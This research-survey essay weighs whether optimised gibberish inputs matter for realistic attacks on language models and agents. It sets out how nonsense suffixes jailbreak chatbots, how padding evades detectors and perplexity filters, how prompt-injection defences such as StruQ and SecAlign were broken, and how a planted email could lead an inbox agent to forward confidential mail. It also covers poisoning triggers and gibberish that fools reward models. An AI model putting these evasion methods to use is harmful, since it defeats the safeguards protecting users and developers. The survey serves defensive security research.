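# Whether gibberish adversarial inputs matter for realistic attacks on text models and agents

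## What gibberish adversarial inputs are and who might read them

An adversarial input is an input that someone designs to make a machine-learning system go wrong. The best-known early examples were images. In one, adding a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda made a program that labels pictures identify it as a gibbon. With a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the input is text, and going wrong means giving an answer or taking an action that the developer or the user did not want. The text can be ordinary prose, such as a made-up story that gets the model to answer a question it should refuse, or gibberish made up of word fragments, stray brackets, scraps of code and foreign words in no apparent order.

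Researchers disagree about how much gibberish adversarial inputs matter outside the laboratory. A person who sees the gibberish will notice it is odd, and a fairly simple program can often detect it. But many systems pass text to a model without anyone looking at it, and the checks that exist vary between systems.

### Goodfellow's definition

The machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial examples" while co-writing a 2013 paper on image recognition. He now prefers the definition in OpenAI's blog post *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which describes them as inputs "that an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake.

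In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) pointed out that this wording does not require the attacker to start from a harmless input and alter it slightly or invisibly. Goodfellow's own unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies, because Goodfellow went looking for a strange setting that would fool a vision program. The attack also doesn't have to work. If only successful attacks counted as adversarial, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended output or action, would always be 100%.

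Dropping the small-change requirement matters a lot for text, because a line of nonsense doesn't resemble any harmless original. The older usage developed around nearly identical pictures and fits such a line badly. Under Goodfellow's definition, the line plainly counts as an adversarial input, but whether it is useful to an attacker depends on whom the attacker has to get past besides the model.

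### Gibberish and its look-alikes

A gibberish adversarial input is text that looks meaningless to people but that someone chose because it steers a model towards an output the attacker wants. Random nonsense, by contrast, mostly does nothing. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) compares the two on a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training. Random sequences outscored the reference answers in 1% of cases, while gibberish optimised automatically for this purpose did so in 98% of cases under one version of the attack and 93% under another.

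Four other kinds of input often go by the same name. The oldest is misspelt text. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) mentions spammers who misspell the words that filters associate with spam. The recipient can still read the advertisement. Text encoded in Base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher looks like nonsense, but anyone with the right decoder can recover its exact meaning. In its catalogue of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists such encodings separately from optimised inputs. It says they work because the model learned to understand the encoding in general training, while its safety training covered mostly plain language.

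The remaining two are normally invisible to people. The security company Trend Micro explains that some Unicode characters do not show up on a user's screen, although the model still receives them. An attacker can also write an instruction in plain English and put it where people will not see it, such as in white letters on a white page. NIST calls this injection hiding. Anyone who finds the instruction can read it.

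The distinction between hidden or encoded text and optimised nonsense affects how to interpret the evidence. A successful attack with a hidden English sentence shows that nobody inspected that part of the page, but not that optimised nonsense would have worked there. The defences also differ, because decoding the text or stripping out invisible characters does nothing against a string whose characters are all visible and which has no plain message to decode.

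### Why nonsense can steer a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. At each position it computes the probability of every possible next token, whether or not the text means anything. An automatic search can therefore look among meaningless strings for one that makes a chosen continuation probable.

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) searched for 20-token strings that would make a model produce a target sentence word for word, with a separate string for each target. They used 800 targets, 200 each from Wikipedia articles, news headlines, corporate emails and AdvBench, a collection of harmful text that attack researchers use. They tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2-Chat and Vicuna, small open models from 2023.

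| Model | Wikipedia | News headlines | Corporate emails | Toxic sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The search succeeded much less often on longer targets. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded 91% of the time on the smaller Vicuna and 71% on the smaller LLaMA. Beyond 22 tokens, those rates fell below 20% and 10%. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the nonsense mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, after which the model builds on what it has already written.

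The search also succeeded more often when the target text was predictable. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is under a language model. An everyday sentence scores low because each word is fairly easy to guess from the words before it, while a jumble scores high. The collections with the lowest average perplexity, Wikipedia and AdvBench, had the highest success rates. This comparison covers only four collections, and Cherepanova and Zou found no clear trend across individual sentences. However, another test supports the idea, since the search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a random string.

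The toxic sentences, which came from AdvBench, were the easiest group to elicit from every model, even though developers had trained the models to avoid toxic output. Cherepanova and Zou conclude that the safety training did not extend to inputs so unlike normal language. That seems right but incomplete, because these sentences were also among the most predictable, which would have made them easy targets with or without safety training. Getting a model to repeat a short toxic sentence that the attacker already has also achieves much less than getting a useful answer to a dangerous question.

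Removing or replacing a single token broke more than 70% of the successful strings, and changing two or more broke over 90%. On the LLaMA models, deleting the punctuation alone broke 97%. An attacker who relies on such a string usually needs it to reach the model unchanged.

Later work has made the strings look less mysterious. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed ten-token strings, mostly on a model called Pythia. The last token had a large effect on the output and often led naturally into its first word. Some of the earlier tokens were keywords loosely related to the output, and a near-synonym could replace them. Others were filler that had to be present, though many unrelated tokens could take their place. Roughly a fifth of the tokens had no effect and could be deleted. If only about one token in five is idle, deleting one at random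 should still break most strings, which matches the fragility result.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found that optimised strings rely on tokens that are rare in the training data, and that a simple classifier using a small part of the model's internal activity could distinguish the strings from natural text with high accuracy. So even when a model responds to nonsense much as it would to a readable prompt, it processes the two differently, and a defender with access to the model's internals could look for that difference.

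In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) optimised noisy versions of short factual passages and then asked models questions about them. Five models not used in the search answered 80% correctly on average, against 98% with the readable passages and 54% with a cruder scramble of the same words. GPT-4o scored 88% on the noisy passages. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the models' ability to filter out irrelevant tokens and infer the meaning from the rest. However, the noisy passages keep many of the original words, so the result is better evidence that models can read through noise than that they share a secret language. The result also concerns harmless passages, not attacks.

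The most recent test, *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026), used inputs with no readable words. These inputs could still draw harmful output from four open models of about 7 billion parameters, for 52% to 90% of targets. However, they took far more searching to find than attacks built around a readable request, and they had far higher perplexity than normal text.

What an attacker can do depends on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and the search that Cherepanova and Zou used needs them. Black-box access means seeing only outputs, although Goodfellow complains that authors use the term inconsistently, and some "black-box" attackers can see quite a lot. Someone without the weights can sometimes search for an input on an open model and try it on a closed one. If the input also works on the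 closed model, this is called transfer. Transfer is why results on small open models could matter for commercial systems.

### What the attacker is allowed to send

Gilmer and colleagues wrote about adversarial examples in general and criticized researchers for defending against attackers nobody had observed. Most papers assumed an attacker who could make only tiny changes to a randomly chosen input. They replaced that assumption with five levels of constraint on the attacker, from the tightest to none. The spam example in the table is theirs, and the other text cases are illustrations.

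| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example in text |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given text, altered so that no person can tell | Swapping a letter in someone else's document for an identical-looking one from another alphabet |
| Content-preserving change | A given text, altered in any way that keeps its content | Rewording a banned article so that a copy-detector misses it |
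| Non-suspicious input | Anything a person would take for genuine | A fake hotel review that a moderator will read |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required message | Spam that must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A user alone with a chatbot, trying to get a refused answer |

Gibberish won't work in the hotel review, but it isn't a problem for the lone chatbot user. Spam falls in between, since an advertisement can still work with nonsense next to it.

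Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case that required an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, because they can deny the attack or continue it for longer, but a cruder attack may still succeed. The paper also shows that the constraints on an attack can depend on whether anyone is present. If a voice assistant obeys a burst of unintelligible noise, the attacker may need a sound that arouses no suspicion when someone is in the room, but can use any sound that works when the room is empty. How suspicious a listener would find a brief odd noise also depends on the surroundings. Much of the argument about gibberish text similarly depends on whether anyone will read it and how suspicious it would seem to them.

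### One message and its possible readers

Suppose an employee manages a company inbox with an agent, a language model that can operate tools. An attacker emails that inbox, hoping the agent will forward confidential messages to an outside address.

A spam filter checks the email first. If the email gets through, the employee may open it before or after the agent does, or not at all. The software around the model may then paraphrase the text or split it into different tokens, which may stop a fragile string from working. A classifier may check for signs of an attack, and a perplexity filter may block text that is too improbable. If the message passes these checks, it reaches the model, which its developer may have trained to ignore instructions from outsiders.

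A second classifier can then examine the model's output, and the agent may have to ask the employee before it forwards anything. The employee sees the proposed action, but quite possibly not the text that prompted it. Someone may also read the logs after the damage is done. NIST lists most of these measures, but a system doesn't have to use them all, and the attacker may not know which ones it uses.

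In direct jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who tries to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. The attacker is the only person certain to see the input, though programs may inspect it and the provider can ban the account. The forwarded-email case is an indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a page, email or file that a model reads while working for someone else. Banning the account makes little sense there, because it belongs to the victim.

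In other settings people read the text, such as moderators checking posts or an editor going through submissions, so an attacker has to consider how they will react to a strange passage. In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants text in the data a model learns from, often with a trigger, which is a word or string that later switches on the planted behaviour. The planted text may have to get past whoever cleans the data, months before anyone types the trigger. NIST warns that finding poisoned samples in a large training set may be very difficult.

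## The view that a practical attack must look natural

Many of the researchers who first studied attacks on text systems thought that a practical attack had to pass for ordinary writing. They worked mainly between 2017 and 2022 and mostly attacked classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Their success rates do not carry over to current chatbots and agents, but their view persists. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, still fault earlier attacks for using "ungrammatical and unnatural" text and look for sensible phrases to replace it.

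### Why visible errors seemed impractical

In their survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) concluded that invalid words and broken syntax would hardly work against a real system, because people easily spot them and grammar-checking software detects them too. A spelling checker might even correct the text before the model received it. They accepted visible errors only for training a model to be more robust. For a practical attack, they wanted changes that were "not only unperceivable, but preserve correct grammar and semantics".

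This position was reasonable for the attacks people had in mind. Someone who wants a fake news article to get past a detector also wants readers to believe the article, and a line of nonsense at the top would put them off even if no filter existed.

Gibberish also looked easy to detect automatically. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) examined a nonsensical three-word phrase that fooled a film-review classifier. The phrase's words had an average frequency of 14 in the review collection, compared with 6,700 for the words in ordinary reviews, so a defender could catch such a phrase by checking how common its words are.

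### Three reasons for wanting natural text

Papers often mix three separate reasons for requiring adversarial inputs to look natural. These are an analogy with images, the need for a valid test, and the attacker's wish to escape notice, which is the only one that concerns security.

The analogy comes from attacks on image classifiers, such as the altered panda photograph. Text doesn't allow changes that faint. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that pixel values vary continuously while words do not, that readers notice even one changed character, and that a tiny edit, such as deleting a "not", can reverse a sentence's meaning. Morris (2020) observed in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* that researchers had not agreed on what "imperceptible" means for text.

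The requirement that an attack look natural was poorly justified for images too, as Gilmer and colleagues argued after finding no convincing real attack that needed it. Zhang and colleagues summarised that criticism in their survey but still asked for unperceivable changes. The requirement for text came from an analogy with images, which gives attackers no reason to follow it.

The concern about valid tests is more substantial. If a researcher alters a sentence and a translation program then translates it differently, the program has made a mistake only if the sentence still means the same thing. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) therefore measures both changes on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *s* be the similarity in meaning between the original and altered inputs, and *d* the proportion by which the translation's similarity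 to a correct one falls. The attack counts as successful if *s* + *d* > 1, or equivalently *d* > 1 − *s*, so it must destroy more of the output's meaning than of the input's.

A valid test doesn't have to look natural. One method Michel and colleagues tried was swapping letters inside a word. This produces an obvious misspelling, but people can usually read it easily, so the meaning survives and the test is fair.

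Checking that the meaning has survived is error-prone because researchers often use a second model to do it. Morris gives an example in which an attack changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The checking model scored the sentences as 93% similar and accepted the change as valid, but the meaning had changed, so the attacked model was right to change its answer.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) raised a related objection in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. They argued that unnatural inputs are not ones that a classifier "is likely to face when deployed", and so give little insight into how it makes decisions or whether it can handle ordinary variation. Their method searched for fluent sentences similar to a given one. In October 2017, they used it to find a sentence about people sitting in a living room eating that Google Translate rendered in German without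 the eating. Any user could have typed that sentence, so finding the error was useful to the developer. In a small pilot study, people judged 86% of the altered sentences generated for one classifier to be grammatical, and 78% of those for a more accurate one.

The objection is weaker when the attack is deliberate, because an attacker who knows that a particular string of nonsense works will type it even if ordinary users never would.

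The remaining reason to make an attack look natural is to avoid notice by a person or system that would otherwise stop it. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the text keeps the meaning of an earlier document.

### What tighter rules did to success rates

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) sorted the requirements for altered text into four kinds. The text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, keep most of the original characters, or avoid arousing suspicion. They illustrated these with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the meaning requirement. Replacing "Shall I" with "Am I gonna" keeps the meaning, but a reader may suspect that someone has altered the line.

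Morris and colleagues did not think every attacker must meet all four constraints. A sentence that seems normal in a young child's homework could look suspicious in an academic paper. People who download an illegally copied PDF may know the uploader altered it and not care.

They then examined two well-known attacks that replace words with synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Both were supposed to preserve meaning, but on a five-point scale, where 4 meant agreeing that the meaning was unchanged, people gave them averages of 3.28 and 2.70. Morris and colleagues tightened the better-rated attack until its output met human standards. They required closer synonyms and closer overall sentence meaning, and added a grammar checker. They also removed the new rules one at a time to see which mattered. The table gives the attack success rate against BERT, a 2018 language model they had adapted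 to each task.

| Task | Original attack | All tighter rules | Without the grammar check | Without the synonym rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 87.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 74.6% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 69.8% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

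Success fell by more than 70 percentage points on every task, mainly because the attack had to keep the original meaning rather than because it had to look natural. Dropping the synonym rule recovered most of the loss, while dropping the grammar check recovered less than two points on any task. Requiring the same meaning makes the test valid, but an attacker who writes a text from scratch, or adds a passage to one, doesn't have to meet that requirement.

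The tighter rules made the altered text harder to notice. Judges asked whether a sentence was real or altered by a computer were right 69.2% of the time before the change and 58.8% after it. Guessing would give 50%.

### From nonsensical phrases to fluent ones

Attacks that add a phrase give a better idea of how much requiring fluency weakens an attack, because the phrase doesn't have to preserve the meaning of an existing text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues searched for short sequences that would mislead a model whatever text came after them. They called these universal triggers, but this report calls them universal phrases, because "trigger" can suggest a planted backdoor and these models had none. Finding a phrase required white-box access, but an attacker could then pass it on to people who had neither that access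 nor any technical skill.

Wallace and colleagues found that placing three unrelated words before favourable film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Longer phrases worked better, with accuracy at 46% for one word and 13% for ten, but they noted that shorter ones were stealthier. They also gave GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, a nonsensical six-token phrase, and 63 of the 100 outputs that followed contained an explicitly racist statement. The phrase had a similar effect on a larger version of GPT-2 that they had not used to find it. They ended by calling for grammatical phrases, partly to make the attacks stealthier.

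Song and colleagues took up that suggestion the next year. They used a text generator to restrict the search to fluent phrases, then compared the results with phrases from Wallace and colleagues' method. The sentence-pair classifier they tested decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows each classifier's accuracy after they added an eight-word phrase, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

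| Correct answer | No phrase | Nonsensical phrase | Fluent phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable review | 89.0% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Unfavourable review | 82.6% | 2.9% | 8.6% |
| Second sentence follows | 89.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 86.5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Second sentence contradicts | 79.8% | 23.0% | 26.8% |

Using fluent phrases weakened the attack by about 11 points at most, and sometimes not at all. This may be the best evidence for the view that attackers should prefer natural text, because even a modest chance of gibberish being detected would justify that loss. However, raters called the fluent phrases natural only 44% of the time, compared with 23% for the nonsensical ones and 83% for real text.

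The sentence-pair results also need some caution, because making an attack look natural can make it a worse test. A fluent phrase put in front of a sentence changes what that sentence claims. One of the phrases used here mentioned a man drowning. The classifier may therefore sometimes have been right to change its answer.

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020) found a similar trade-off. It tested irrelevant texts made so that a model would wrongly choose them as the best reply in a conversation. Nonsensical texts ranked first 99% of the time and natural-looking ones 86%. The paper notes that simple filtering could remove the nonsensical texts, in which case an attacker could use only the natural-looking ones.

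The loss in attack success was sometimes much larger. Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) attacked a hate speech detector in *NaturalAdversaries*. People judged 73% of the examples from their most natural method realistic, against 53% and 27% for two older methods, but those examples fooled the detector only 21% of the time, against 69% and 30%. Gabriel and colleagues did not think this settled which attack was more effective, because they also wanted examples that help developers fix realistic failures, an aim a spammer would not share.

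### The security argument, premise by premise

Stripped of the analogy with images and the concern for valid tests, the argument that attackers need natural-looking text has four premises:

1. A person or program inspects the input.
2. The inspector notices that it is odd.
3. Noticing leads to blocking, in time to prevent the harm.
4. The attacker cannot hide the text from the inspector instead.

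If all four premises hold, gibberish fails and the attacker needs text that reads like ordinary writing. All four plausibly hold for a fake hotel review, which the attacker can't hide from moderators because customers have to see it. But each premise can fail for a different reason, and gibberish may work if even one does.

Human inspection can't stop an attack if the text goes straight to a model, as with a document that only software opens, or if a person reads the text only after the model has acted on it.

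Inspection can miss gibberish. A reader may skim a long page, or the nonsense may sit among computer code, product numbers or a language the reader doesn't know. A program can detect only what it measures. Song, Rush and Shmatikov produced some texts that were even less fluent than their ordinary nonsense and yet evaded a perplexity filter, so a text can pass a filter even if a person would find it absurd.

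An attack may also succeed even when a person or filter notices the gibberish. A reader might mistake it for a formatting error and carry on, or be unable to remove it. A company might set its filter to record odd messages without blocking them, to avoid losing harmless ones. Some audiences want the attack to succeed. In an example from Gilmer and colleagues, viewers of a pirated boxing match tolerate obvious cropping that helps the stream evade a copyright detector.

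An attacker who can hide text from people, for instance in white letters on a white page, doesn't need to make it look natural to them. Hiding is less effective against a filter that reads the underlying text, since the filter receives the same characters as the model. An attacker who faces both human readers and a filter might therefore still have to make the hidden text fluent enough to pass the filter.

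## The view that unnatural attacks were dismissed too readily

By 2022, researchers routinely required attacks to look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues questioned this requirement in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (2022). They argue that someone trying to get a message past an automatic detector needs the detector to let it through and readers to still understand it, and that it usually matters little whether readers can tell the text has been tampered with.

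### Four uses of adversarial text

Chen and colleagues blame the confusion on researchers using adversarial text for four purposes without saying which. The text can expose weaknesses that real attackers might exploit, test how a model copes with unusual input from ordinary users, help explain how the model reaches its decisions, or make a model more robust when added to its training data. Small, tidy changes make sense in training data, where quality matters, but someone trying to post a banned insult has other priorities, which Chen and colleagues ranked.

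| Attacker's goal | Measure | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Fool the detector | Attack success rate | First |
| Keep the harmful meaning | Human ratings | First |
| Need few attempts and little computing | Number of queries to the detector | First |
| Change the text as little as possible | Number of characters edited | Second |
| Produce well-written text | Perplexity and grammar errors | Second |

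They also thought researchers had been testing attacks on the wrong tasks. Of the eleven earlier attack papers they surveyed, only three included a task an attacker might care about, such as getting past a fake-news or hate-speech detector. The rest used tasks like sorting film reviews. Many of the methods also needed hundreds of queries per message and relied on the detector's confidence scores, which a website would not normally show to the person posting.

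### What the crude method achieved

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues chose five tasks: detecting unreliable news, fake reviews, abusive posts, spam and leaks of sensitive company information. They used two datasets for each and named the collection Advbench, which is different from the AdvBench that Cherepanova and Zou used. The attacker could see only whether the detector accepted or rejected a message.

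Their own attack, which needed no expertise, misspelt or split words and added irrelevant ones until the detector's decision changed. They compared it with five published methods. Of these, BERT-Attack had the highest success rate on eight of the ten datasets. It replaces words with alternatives suggested by a language model. The table shows the success rate and average number of queries for their attack and for BERT-Attack.

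| Dataset | Crude method | Queries | BERT-Attack | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 7.2% | 300 | 7.0% | 3,967 |
| Satirical news (SATNews) | 4.4% | 324 | 30.6% | 5,102 |
| Beauty product reviews (Amazon-LB) | 38.7% | 219 | 43.0% | 1,625 |
| Computer-written reviews (CGFake) | 97.2% | 37 | 94.6% | 401 |
| Hateful tweets (HSOL) | 72.4% | 18.5 | 56.8% | 139 |
| Abusive Wikipedia comments (Jigsaw2018) | 64.2% | 79 | 40.4% | 451 |
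| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 1.1% | 60 | 2.2% | 4,336 |
| Spam (Enron) | 6.5% | 57 | 1.4% | 2,955 |
| Sensitive information (EDENCE) | 84.5% | 21 | 90.3% | 141 |
| Sensitive information (FAS) | 82.0% | 53 | 92.4% | 306 |

Each method had the higher success rate on five of the ten datasets. The crude method needed far fewer queries on all ten, and its messages kept their meaning much better. Human raters scored how much of the harmful meaning survived, from 0 to 2. The crude method averaged 1.98 on abusive posts and 1.78 on reviews, while BERT-Attack averaged 0.35 and 0.45. Many of BERT-Attack's successes were useless to an attacker because the messages that got past the detector no longer made their point.

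Every method did poorly on spam, so the crude method's 1.1% there doesn't suggest that attackers should have written more carefully. Chen and colleagues attribute the low rates to the decisions-only rule and to distinctive features of these tasks, on which the detector was over 99% accurate before any attack. They tested only one detector, built on the 2018 language model BERT, so the figures are a poor guide to what would get past a current one.

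Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news are more effective when they are fluent and look natural. They give polish lower priority only when it conflicts with the other goals. The same concession should apply to fake reviews. The raters judged only whether a review's false content survived, so the 97.2% measures how often a review gets posted, not how often shoppers believe it. The argument is more convincing for abuse, where the victim only has to understand the insult, and for leaked information, where the recipient may be part of the scheme.

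### From misspelt posts to nonsense strings

People can still read the messages in this experiment, as well as the five real posts that Chen and colleagues collected from Chinese social media. The people who wrote those posts had swapped or inserted characters, or added irrelevant words, to evade detection. The evidence therefore supports the claim that misspelt text matters for realistic attacks much more directly than it supports the same claim about gibberish.

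The padding is closer to gibberish, since it adds nothing to the message and serves only to influence the detector. On both abuse datasets, the method added 180 copies of one friendly word. The tweets in one of them averaged only 14 words, so nearly all of the attacked text was padding. Yet perplexity on that dataset fell by about 98%. Chen and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that language models have seen a lot of similarly informal writing online. Repetition seems a simpler explanation, because a model can easily predict the hundredth copy of a word. On the review datasets, where the method added only 11 words, perplexity rose. A perplexity filter might therefore have passed tweets that people would find absurd, although a grammar checker would have flagged them, because the attack added about 45 grammar errors to each.

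A defence that looks for rare words also did poorly. It flagged 30% of the crude method's successful tweets, compared with 86% and 90% of those from two methods that substitute synonyms. This is not surprising, because its designers built it to catch word substitutions, but it illustrates the danger of preparing only for the kind of attack that researchers prefer to study.

In 2023, Andy Zou (not the Zou who wrote with Cherepanova) and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method automatically searches for a nonsense suffix that a user adds to a request so that a chatbot will answer instead of refusing. Like Chen and colleagues' padded tweets, the input has a readable part that carries the meaning and a meaningless part that influences the machine, but it doesn't have to be understood by a human audience.

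### Testing the wider argument

The case for taking gibberish seriously therefore rests partly on claims that Chen and colleagues did not test. Many systems pass text to a model without anyone reading it, and the filters used instead of human readers make mistakes. Safety training also uses mostly ordinary language, so it may not prepare models for gibberish. If so, a developer who tests a defence only on readable attacks may overrate it. These claims are all plausible, but some support the conclusion better than others.

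If no human reads the input, an attacker can use gibberish without a person noticing, but that alone is no reason to prefer gibberish, since no person would notice a plainly worded instruction either.

The attacker also can't count on the model receiving the string in the form that worked in the laboratory. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which presents a toolkit for testing attacks, points out that many searches choose tokens directly, while a company that hosts a model usually accepts only text and splits it into tokens itself. Where the attacker's string meets the surrounding text, characters can merge into tokens that the search never considered. Earlier toolkits missed these merges because they checked the string in isolation. Such strings are fragile, so some published successes may depend on inputs that no customer of a hosted model could send. This doubt about realism applies whether or not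 the string looks natural.

Filters do make mistakes, as the padded tweets suggest, but an attacker cares how well nonsense works compared with the alternatives. If a filter misses a tenth of nonsense strings and half of readable attacks, the attacker still has a good reason to write readable ones. Boreiko and colleagues have since studied how far automatic filters push attackers of chatbots toward readable text.

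Cherepanova and Zou's results offer only ambiguous support for the claim about safety training. The gap, if there is one, may be temporary, because developers can train against nonsense too. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) uses the word "purple" as a stand-in for unsafe output and examines models trained to avoid it. This training made nonsense suffixes harder to find. The search needed longer strings, more steps and sometimes a hand-made starting point, and took an average of 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor. It still succeeded in many cases, so the training did not close the gap.

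*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that developers overrate their defences. The researchers examined StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore instructions planted in the material it is working on. Earlier tests had found attack success rates near zero. They ran a stronger search using copies of each model saved at different stages of its defensive training, which a real attacker would not have. Success rates rose to as much as 100% against StruQ and 96% against SecAlign.

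The planted instruction in the main test only told the model to print a particular word, so these figures measure obedience to an outsider, not actual damage. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters. But the attack did not depend entirely on privileged access, since Yang and colleagues found that strings developed on one model could also work on a defended model that someone else had released.

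StruQ and SecAlign looked strong in earlier tests because the search for nonsense suffixes was too weak. Their developers had not restricted themselves to readable text, since those tests already included suffixes from Andy Zou and colleagues' method. People who say that testers should not neglect gibberish often have this result in mind, but it supports a slightly different lesson, that testers should search harder. Yang and colleagues add that other researchers have since broken both defences with realistic attacks, and that people writing attacks by hand still succeed. A developer who tested only on readable text, but tried hard enough, might have found the problem too.

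The choice of test dataset can matter as much as the kind of attack. *OET* (2025) tried transferred nonsense strings on the same two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ reduced the attack success rate to zero on six datasets but failed on two others. On one of those, a set of trivia questions, attacks succeeded more often than they had against the undefended model. SecAlign lowered the success rate on several datasets but introduced new weaknesses on others.

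### Whether anyone really dismissed gibberish

The complaint is partly fair for the years before 2023. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues ruled out visible errors in practical attacks, and most of the methods that Chen and colleagues reviewed tried to keep the text looking normal. But the dismissal was not complete, since Wallace and colleagues published their nonsensical phrases also in 2019, and others built on them.

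The complaint is much harder to sustain after 2023. Yang and colleagues call Andy Zou and colleagues' method "a standard robustness test", and researchers have extended it from jailbreaking to indirect prompt injection. Its results have not been easy to interpret. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) lists reported success rates against the same small Llama model that range from 88% in the original paper to 23.7% in a later one. But researchers were still publishing on the subject in late 2025, with *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), and in October 2026, with *FlipJev* (2026).

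Security guidance also covers gibberish inputs. NIST's catalogue includes optimised inputs, and so does the list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose advice many software developers follow. In one of the nine example scenarios in OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an attacker adds "a seemingly meaningless string of characters" to a prompt to get past safety measures. The entry also warns that an injection can work even if people can't see or read it. OWASP (2026) released a new edition in August, which still says that the input need not be readable, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells tests of AI agents.

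The cruder tricks that Chen and colleagues wanted people to study may still be neglected, if anything is. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) describes character-level attacks as "comparatively under-explored" next to ordinary jailbreaks and prompt injections. Researchers have an incentive to call their own topic neglected, so this is weak evidence. Still, the nonsense suffix became a routine part of testing within a couple of years, and no attack based on misspellings or odd characters has done the same.

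### A likely attack or a research probe

Researchers can have good reasons to study gibberish inputs even if attackers rarely use them. Finding such inputs in a test suite or a list of risks is therefore poor evidence that they are common in real attacks.

Prompt injection came first in OWASP's latest ranking of LLM risks, but on incident counts alone it would not have made the top ten, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Respan reports that OWASP gathered 7,714 real incidents and gave them a quarter of the weight in the ranking, with a vote among practitioners making up the rest. OWASP's explanation for the low count is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so fewer successful ones reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried prompt injection. The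 category includes both readable and unreadable prompt injections, so the ranking doesn't show how often attackers use gibberish.

The argument for gibberish as a research probe doesn't depend on those numbers. Catherine Olsson made it about images in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019). Olsson thought adversarial examples deserved serious concern but found most of the usual justifications "overly literal". An altered picture is valuable as a proof of concept. If a system is safe only when its classifier never makes an obvious mistake, one such picture shows that the system is unsafe, whether or not any criminal would use it.

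The security researcher Nicholas Carlini makes a similar argument in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. A well-known altered photograph made a program mistake a cat for guacamole. Carlini says this is not a real threat, because nobody is going to attack anyone that way, but that it shows how easily someone can make a machine-learning model fail. In a set of slides, Carlini (2021) also urged researchers to attack real systems with realistic threat models, and suggested content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets.

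A successful probe is much stronger evidence than a failed one. One working string proves that the model can fail, however strange the string looks. A failed search may only mean that the search was poor, as happened with StruQ and SecAlign. The spread from 88% to 23.7% on a single model is another reason for developers not to be very reassured by a low score. A high score is also limited evidence if the search needed the model's weights or copies saved during training, because it then shows that a weakness exists but not that an outsider could find it.

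Gibberish could cause trouble even without an attacker when a model is trained using a reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) points out that most schemes for making advanced AI safe rely on helper models, such as reward models, to train or check the main one. Training pushes the main model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so readability matters only if it affects the score. Researchers have found gibberish that a reward model nearly always prefers to the reference answer. They had to search for it deliberately, and ordinary training might never come across anything similar. If it did, the developer would end up with a faulty model.

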